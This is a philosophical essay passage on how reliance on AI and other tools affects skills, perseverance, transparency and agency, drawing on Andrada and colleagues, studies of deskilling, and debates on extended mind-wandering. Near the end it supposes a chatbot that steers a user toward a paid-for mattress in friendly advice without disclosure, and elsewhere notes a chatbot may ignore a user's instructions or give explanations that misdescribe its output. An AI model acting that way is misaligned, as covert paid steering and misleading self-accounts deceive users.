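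Andrada and Carter's 2025 paper in *Social Epistemology* presents four problems that technology raises for anti-intellectualism, according to its abstract on PhilPeople. According to *Smart Moral Technologies and Anti-Intellectualism about Abilities*, they also list general questions about how any ability relates to the technology connected with it, how we should evaluate that relationship, and what people can know about it. With Neil, for example, we could ask whether the Eyeborg is part of his skill, whether he deserves full credit for the museum, and how he would find out that the device had begun to confuse two shades of green.

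### Whether reliance wears skills away

Marta can regulate her system because she reads Spanish. If she stops practising, she may slowly lose that ability without noticing and end up in Paul's position. Psychologists, working separately from Andrada, have begun to study this kind of loss. Their findings are relevant to her claim that being able to do more with a computer doesn't always amplify a person's own ability, and to whether people who rely on AI will keep the skills they need to correct it. The findings don't establish whether a tool can be part of a skill.

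We have to distinguish how well people perform with AI from how well they perform later without it. If we had seen only the practice scores of the students who let AI solve their mathematics problems, we would have thought it helped them learn.

Cash and colleagues also describe a study of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. In the three months before they got an AI detection tool, the endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in about 28.4% of patients. Over the next three months, they had the tool for a random selection of cases. In the cases without it, they found adenomas in 22.4% of patients, a fall of about a fifth.

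This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the doctors had lost some skill. The study retrospectively compared earlier and later patients, and the later ones may simply have had fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have been looking less carefully because they had got used to a tool that pointed things out. That would still be bad for patients, but it would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

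Using AI can weaken knowledge as well as skill. In a study by Melumad and Yun (2025), which Cash and colleagues summarise, people learned about a topic using either Google or AI and then had to advise a friend without either. The AI users spent less time learning and learned less. Their advice was shorter and less distinctive, and raters found it less helpful. The AI users also felt less ownership of what they knew. Google users had to open links and put the information together themselves, while the AI did this for its users.

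Cash and colleagues expect people who offload a skill entirely to AI to lose it or fail to acquire it. They are less worried about basic abilities such as working memory and attention. Training these abilities usually improves only the trained task, which gives some reason to think that offloading won't damage them much either. But they leave open what effects offloading might have over decades or in early childhood. Their short review doesn't give sample sizes for the studies it discusses. It also doesn't show that every way of using AI has the same effect, since a student who asks for a hint, for example, still has to solve the problem.

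The timing of AI use may matter too. Pillay (2026), in *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?*, reports an experiment by researchers at the Universities of Chicago and Toronto in which people analysed documents and argued critically. When they had too little time, access to AI from the start improved their work. When they had enough time, using it early made their work worse. They remembered less, narrowed their thinking too soon and stuck to the model's first framing of the issue. People who used AI later, after thinking the problem through themselves, engaged more deeply with opposing views. These results mostly concern the quality of work done with AI, so they don't show that anyone lost a lasting skill. But they suggest that people can stay in charge of the work by forming their own view first and then comparing it with the model's answer.

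Steven Shaw of the University of Pennsylvania co-authored the paper that coined the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting AI's output without scrutinizing it or using one's own intuition. He told Pillay that people who offload memory or navigation normally keep their agency, but that in surrender "you're just following". Paul does something close to this, and of all this research, the work on surrender bears most directly on Andrada's condition. Shaw delegates to AI all the time and doesn't think people should avoid it, but he tries to think before he prompts. An experiment could test for self-regulation by making an AI system less accurate without warning and seeing which users notice. A test without AI would be less direct, because Marta might translate slowly on her own and still be excellent at supervising the system.

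Sam Gilbert, who researches cognition at University College London, doubts that AI will cause widespread deskilling. He points out that people had similar fears about Google and television. Maps gave people less reason to memorise routes, but people can still memorise them. This fits what Cash and colleagues say about basic abilities. It is less reassuring about particular skills, because a translator who has to check a leaflet today needs to know Spanish already. Zana Buçinca, who studies how people work with AI, told Pillay that we expect experts to catch AI's mistakes while removing the effort through which people become experts. A beginner who starts out like Paul may therefore never gain Marta's expertise.

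### Saving effort for something better

Even if people keep their skills, they might lose intellectual perseverance, the disposition to keep pursuing intellectual goals when they become difficult. Turner (2022) considered this danger in *Neuromedia, Cognitive Offloading, and Intellectual Perseverance*. Neuromedia is the philosopher Michael Lynch's name for an imagined brain implant that would let people use the functions of a smartphone and access all of Wikipedia by thought alone.

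Turner argues that people develop and keep intellectual virtues only through sustained mental activity, such as questioning, inferring and imagining. Offloading reduces this activity, and too much of it can make people mentally lazy or passive, which can stop them from developing intellectual virtues or make them lose the ones they have. Turner thinks moderate offloading poses no real risk, and says there is no exact point at which it becomes excessive. Whether offloading is excessive depends on how often people use a tool and how many kinds of task they give it. A calculator does one narrow job now and then. By the same measure, a chatbot that someone consults all day about work, health and family arguments is much closer to neuromedia.

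Turner accepts that managing a tool takes effort, since Otto has to write, read and update his notes. But Turner argues that this effort is often trivial compared with the effort the tool saves, and that more advanced tools will take over more of the managing. This is a problem for Andrada's hope that self-regulation will keep people's skills their own. As AI systems get better at checking their own work, users may have fewer occasions to practice correcting them.

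Turner also considers the reply that a tool isn't doing a person's thinking for them if it has become part of their mind. But a tool could extend someone's thinking and still weaken their character. Marta's translation skill might include her AI system even as she becomes less willing to struggle with a difficult paragraph, so showing that her know-how is extended wouldn't show that the extension is good for her.

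Turner accepts some offloading, because people who do it responsibly may be able to save their perseverance for goals they value more. A historian who has AI transcribe a thousand letters might spend the following year working out why two witnesses disagreed, but she might not. The people who learned with AI in Melumad and Yun's study spent less time learning, and we don't know whether they did anything more worthwhile with the time they saved. The person's goal also matters. Transcription may be drudgery for the historian, but a student who is learning to read old handwriting needs to do it herself.

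## What users need to see of an AI tool, and how it can redirect them

A historian who uses AI to transcribe old letters should know how often it misreads the handwriting. She may also want to know whether she is getting worse at reading it herself. But while she reads a transcript, she wants to think about the letters, not the software.

People ask for two different things under the name of "transparency". A tool has transparency-in-use when a skilled user can attend to the task rather than to the tool. It has reflective transparency when people can see how it works, its material basis and its effects on its users. Andrada and colleagues point out that an expert group advising the European Commission made transparency one of seven key requirements for AI in 2019 without defining it further.

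A tool can have either kind of transparency without the other. The philosopher Michael Wheeler notes that someone may understand exactly how a device works even when it is broken, and that people can use a device smoothly without knowing what goes on inside it. Andrada and her co-authors ask how each kind of transparency helps people act, and leave aside whether a tool must go unnoticed to be part of the mind.

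They say transparency-in-use comes only with skill. A driver has to learn to read the symbols on a navigation screen and to work the controls without fumbling. Chatbots are unusual because anyone who can read and write can use one fluently within minutes, whereas a carpenter needs years to use a plane with such ease. Ease of use is therefore a poor sign that someone has mastered a chatbot, because it comes before they have learned when the answers are likely to be wrong.

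### What there is to see

Andrada and colleagues divide reflective transparency into three kinds. Information transparency is the disclosure of facts about a system, such as what algorithm it uses and what data its developers trained it on. How much the developers should disclose depends on who is asking. A patient using a symptom checker may want to know how often it misses a serious illness, while a regulator may want to examine the medical records used to train it. Even the designers of a neural network often can't say exactly how it arrived at an output. Andrada and her colleagues accept that this makes disclosure hard, but they don't think it necessarily excuses the designers.

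Material transparency concerns the hardware, the energy it uses, and the people who mine the metals and build the machines. Andrada and her colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that training some AI systems can emit as much carbon as five cars over their lifetimes, and a report on child labour in cobalt mines. Someone could understand an algorithm perfectly and know none of this. These facts have little to do with whether the tool's answers are true, but they may affect whether a person wants to use it.

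Transformational transparency concerns how a tool changes its user. Heavy use of GPS, for example, can alter how well people find their way and what methods they use, for better or worse, but ordinary users have no access to data about this. A tool is transformationally opaque when it changes a person's capacities in ways the person can't detect.

*AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a taxi driver who always has her navigation app on, though it uses the example for a different purpose. She gets around the city very competently, and the app may make her a safer driver, but she could barely navigate without it. Suppose a second driver knew the city well ten years ago but has since forgotten it. Their working days would look the same, and neither driver would learn from them what she could do alone.

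The second driver might find out when her phone battery died. Andrada and her co-authors mention a "capability echo", in which a user feels a system's absence as a loss of capability. But this feeling can be misleading, since someone may panic without the app and still find the way home, or feel confident and get lost. People have trouble noticing such changes in themselves. Researchers could see the fall in the endoscopists' detection rate only by comparing the records of many patients.

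Neither driver would learn anything about herself from seeing the navigation app's code. They would learn more by driving without the app once a month. The app could help by hiding the route on familiar journeys and showing the driver afterwards how she had done. But a company that profits from people's reliance has little reason to offer this, and Andrada and her co-authors warn that companies may deliberately entice people to rely on systems that change their capacities.

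### Driving, planning and scrolling

Andrada and colleagues use the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between basic and strong agency to decide how much transparency of each kind people need. Basic agency is the capacity to act. Strong agency adds the capacity to reflect on one's actions, evaluate and regulate oneself, and organise projects over time. Transparency-in-use mainly supports basic agency, and reflective transparency mainly supports strong agency.

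In a footnote, they say they aren't claiming this distinction is correct, and that the two forms of agency may be much more intertwined. A driver who notices her app keeps sending her down narrow lanes and ignores it at the next junction is acting and regulating her action at the same time. The distinction is still useful for thinking about design, as their main example shows.

Someone driving with Google Maps needs to keep her attention on the road, so an app that kept interrupting her with explanations would be dangerous. But when she plans the trip beforehand, she may want to know why the app recommends one route, or to change how it chooses. The app can serve both needs by offering the detail when it is safe to look at. The two kinds of transparency can therefore often be reconciled by providing them at different times, just as Otto can check his notebook one day and rely on it the next.

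Timing doesn't solve everything, because the driver has to doubt the app while she is driving if it directs her onto a flooded road. She can do this without knowing anything about the algorithm because she can see the water. Doubting a tool is harder when the user has no such way to check it.

Their other example is EdgeRank, the system Facebook used to rank the posts in people's feeds. It made keeping up with friends so easy that users hardly noticed the ranking. But the ranking process was hidden from them, and they could do little to customise it. EdgeRank also differs from Google Maps in a way the paper doesn't discuss. A driver has a destination and knows whether she has reached it. Someone scrolling through a feed usually has no such goal, so she can't tell from the result that the ranking has served her badly.

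Andrada and her co-authors recommend that the AI systems people use pervasively offer some degree of both kinds of transparency, at least if the aim is to promote human agency. They add that the right balance for promoting trust may be different. They also accept some reflective opacity, since having too much to look at can stop people from acting. They worry about heavy reliance on systems that are easy to use and hard to see into, because these can bias people's actions in ways they can't detect.

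### Whether seeing into a system gives control over it

Andrada and her co-authors say only that reflective transparency potentially gives people more control. A man who learns that a bank's algorithm turned down his loan application because of his postcode understands the decision, but to get a loan he still needs a way to appeal or another bank. People can also have control without insight. If a social network lets its users see the newest posts first, they can avoid the ranking without knowing how it works.

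The control may also belong to a group. No single user can redesign Facebook, but researchers who can see how it ranks posts may find something that leads a legislature to act. An individual may therefore benefit from transparency even if she never reads what the company discloses.

Andrada and colleagues suggest that making technologies customisable may be one of the fundamental ways of embedding AI in society. Large language models are, in one respect, unusually easy to customise. A student can tell a chatbot in plain English to give hints and never solutions, which would make it more like the tutor in the mathematics experiment than like the tool that did the students' work for them.

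But giving the model instructions doesn't show the student how it works. She can find out whether it follows them only by watching what it does, and it may follow them for a week and then give her the answer when she begs for it. If she asks why it gave a particular answer, its explanation is more generated text, which may not describe what produced that answer. People can customise a model much more deeply when its weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training, are openly available, because they can download and retrain it. Even then, they can change how it behaves without understanding those numbers.

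Ordinary users can realistically customise a language model, but they mostly can't understand how it works. They probably don't need to, and would gain more from knowing how often the model is wrong about the kind of question they are asking, whether anyone has paid to influence its answers, and when the company last replaced it. A company can disclose all of this without first figuring out how neural networks work. Many people never change a default setting, so whoever sets the defaults makes much of the choice for them.

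### Amanda in the coffee queue

A tool can also change what its user is trying to do. In *Extended mind-wandering*, Bruineberg and Fabry (2022) argue that philosophers of extended cognition were slow to consider this because they concentrated on people who use tools successfully to complete a task, such as Otto, who uses his notebook to get to the museum. But Bruineberg and Fabry cite estimates that mind-wandering makes up 25–50% of people's waking thought. People also often use their phones without any task in mind. One study that tracked smartphone users for five days found that they spent an average of 145 minutes a day on their phones, spread over 76 sessions.

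Bruineberg and Fabry proposed that idle scrolling can be extended mind-wandering, in which a person's thoughts drift partly through the phone. In one of their examples, Amanda checks a few apps while queuing for coffee, then puts her phone away when her turn comes and orders.

In her 2023 post for The Brains Blog, Andrada compared two versions of a scene in which Amanda buys coffee. In one, Amanda leaves her phone alone and thinks about her cat, then about a conversation she overheard, climate change, and the sunlight in her window that morning. She then orders her coffee. In the other, she scrolls through a social media feed containing ads for green smoothies and plant-based protein bars selected for her. She orders her coffee and also buys some other products that she hadn't intended to buy before she took out her phone.

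Andrada doesn't dispute that the scrolling may be extended cognition, but she doubts that it is mind-wandering, which we intuitively think of as roaming freely among our own thoughts. Designers, advertisers and other users have organised much of what passes through Amanda's mind, and they can easily change her goals for their own benefit. Andrada suggests, as a possibility worth exploring, that the scrolling might be better described as extended mental manipulation or "mind invasion", a phrase she takes from the philosopher Jan Slaby.

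She also describes a rival reading, on which the two Amandas differ only in degree and in where the influence comes from. Even the daydreaming Amanda thinks about climate change because other people have told her about it. The unplanned purchase doesn't prove much, since the smell of fresh pastry could have had the same effect. The feed differs in that somebody targeted Amanda in particular, by a method she can't see. Targeting and concealment come in degrees too, so the rival reading is probably right. But differences in degree can still matter, so the rival reading gives us no reason to worry less about the feed.

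Bruineberg and Fabry answered in *Jelle Bruineberg and Regina Fabry's reply to commentaries on extended mind wandering*. They don't think an episode must be either mind-wandering or manipulation. They adopt the term "railroading" from another commentary, Lucy Osler's *Extended mind-wandering and cognitive rail-roading*. In game design, railroading means letting players go only where the story needs them while keeping up the illusion that they are exploring freely. Amanda's scrolling may likewise feel unguided to her, even though an outside observer can see that others have laid out the route.

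This seems right, and Andrada had herself asked whether scrolling could be both. "Mind-wandering" describes how Amanda's attention moves, while "mind invasion" describes who directs it and for whose benefit. But the reply makes the second Amanda's situation look worse. If people can feel free while others steer them, feeling free is no evidence that nobody is steering, and Amanda could reflect carefully on her own thoughts without noticing that she was being steered.

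Osler adds that apps differ. Someone who scrolls absent-mindedly through her own photos or calendar may end up thinking about her life and plans, as daydreamers often do. How long people spend on their phones is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone is redirecting them.

### Whose goals the tool serves

If Amanda's phone is part of her mind, manipulating her feed may be closer to tampering with her memory than to putting up a billboard. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, two of whom are Andrada's co-authors, discuss manipulation, mental privacy and agency in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*. Bruineberg and Fabry note that the parts of a mind that lie in the environment are more open to interference than the rest, especially when they are digital and designed almost entirely by a company.

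Telakivi and colleagues point out that we can ask whether someone is in control of what she does without first settling where her mind ends. They imagine Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD who has anxiety attacks during training and sometimes bullies his teammates to relieve them, though he usually tries not to. Then he gets an AI-based smartwatch that detects the signs of an attack, buzzes, and reminds him to do something calming, and his behaviour improves.

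The watch influences Ilari at least as much as the feed influences Amanda. The difference is that he already wanted to stay calm, and the watch helps him do that. So Andrada's worry can't be about influence itself. The worry would apply to Ilari too if the manufacturer began timing the reminders to sell him a subscription, even if the watch still calmed him down.

The same test applies to chatbots, which Andrada's post doesn't discuss. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to sleep better, and it recommends a particular mattress because the manufacturer has paid for the recommendation. He is concentrating on a task, so his mind isn't wandering. But the chatbot has redirected him from improving his sleep to shopping for a mattress, and the recommendation is harder to recognise than an ad in a feed because it's written in the same friendly prose as the good advice about caffeine. A little information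 transparency would help a lot here, because he could discount the recommendation if the chatbot's maker disclosed the payment.

### Distorted mirrors and adapted preferences

Disclosure helps less with beauty filters, which use AI to detect and alter facial features in photos, because people who apply a filter to their own face usually know they have done so. Andrada (2025) argues that they are still looking into distorted mirrors curated by AI. She says they may come to feel differently about their unfiltered faces, and repeated exposure may make the filtered face look normal to them. The filter can change the standard by which they judge themselves without anyone having to persuade them.

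An experiment by Makenzie Schroeder and Elizabeth Behm-Morawitz supports the first of these effects. Reynolds (2025) discusses it for the British Psychological Society in *Beauty filtered selfies are more damaging than filtered photos of others*. According to PsyPost's *Social self-comparison*, people who tried a slimming filter on themselves had worse outcomes than people who watched someone else use it or who used a filter that didn't change their appearance. For example, they were more likely to have distressing thoughts about flaws in their bodies. Participants answered the questions after a single exposure, so the experiment doesn't show whether filtered faces come to look normal over months of use. But it does suggest that a tool can affect people who know full well what it does. They still can't see the change in themselves, which is an example of transformational opacity.

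Andrada calls this way of looking at oneself a new cultural practice and thinks people can criticise and change it. CSIC's *Investigaciones y Proyectos Ramón y Cajal* (2025), the programme for a day of talks that October, lists her current project, whose title translates as "Technologies of the mind: enculturation, cognitive development and the challenge of flourishing". Her publication list on PhilPeople has no 2026 paper on generative AI.

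Her chapter on adaptive preferences raises a harder problem. Feminist philosophers use this term for preferences that people, particularly women, form under oppression and come to endorse, which helps keep them subordinate. A girl whose family has always discouraged her from studying may sincerely say she has no interest in university. According to the abstract, Andrada applies the idea to subordinated groups in general and uses extended cognition to examine how such preferences form.

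If tools help to form preferences like these, it isn't enough to ask whether a tool serves the user's own goals, and it is less clear that customisation will protect people. A woman who has learned to expect little from her career might have a chatbot find her undemanding jobs close to home. She would have chosen every setting herself, and nobody would have redirected her. A friend might ask why she no longer applies for the jobs she used to want. A chatbot could too, but its designers would then have to decide whose preferences it should question.
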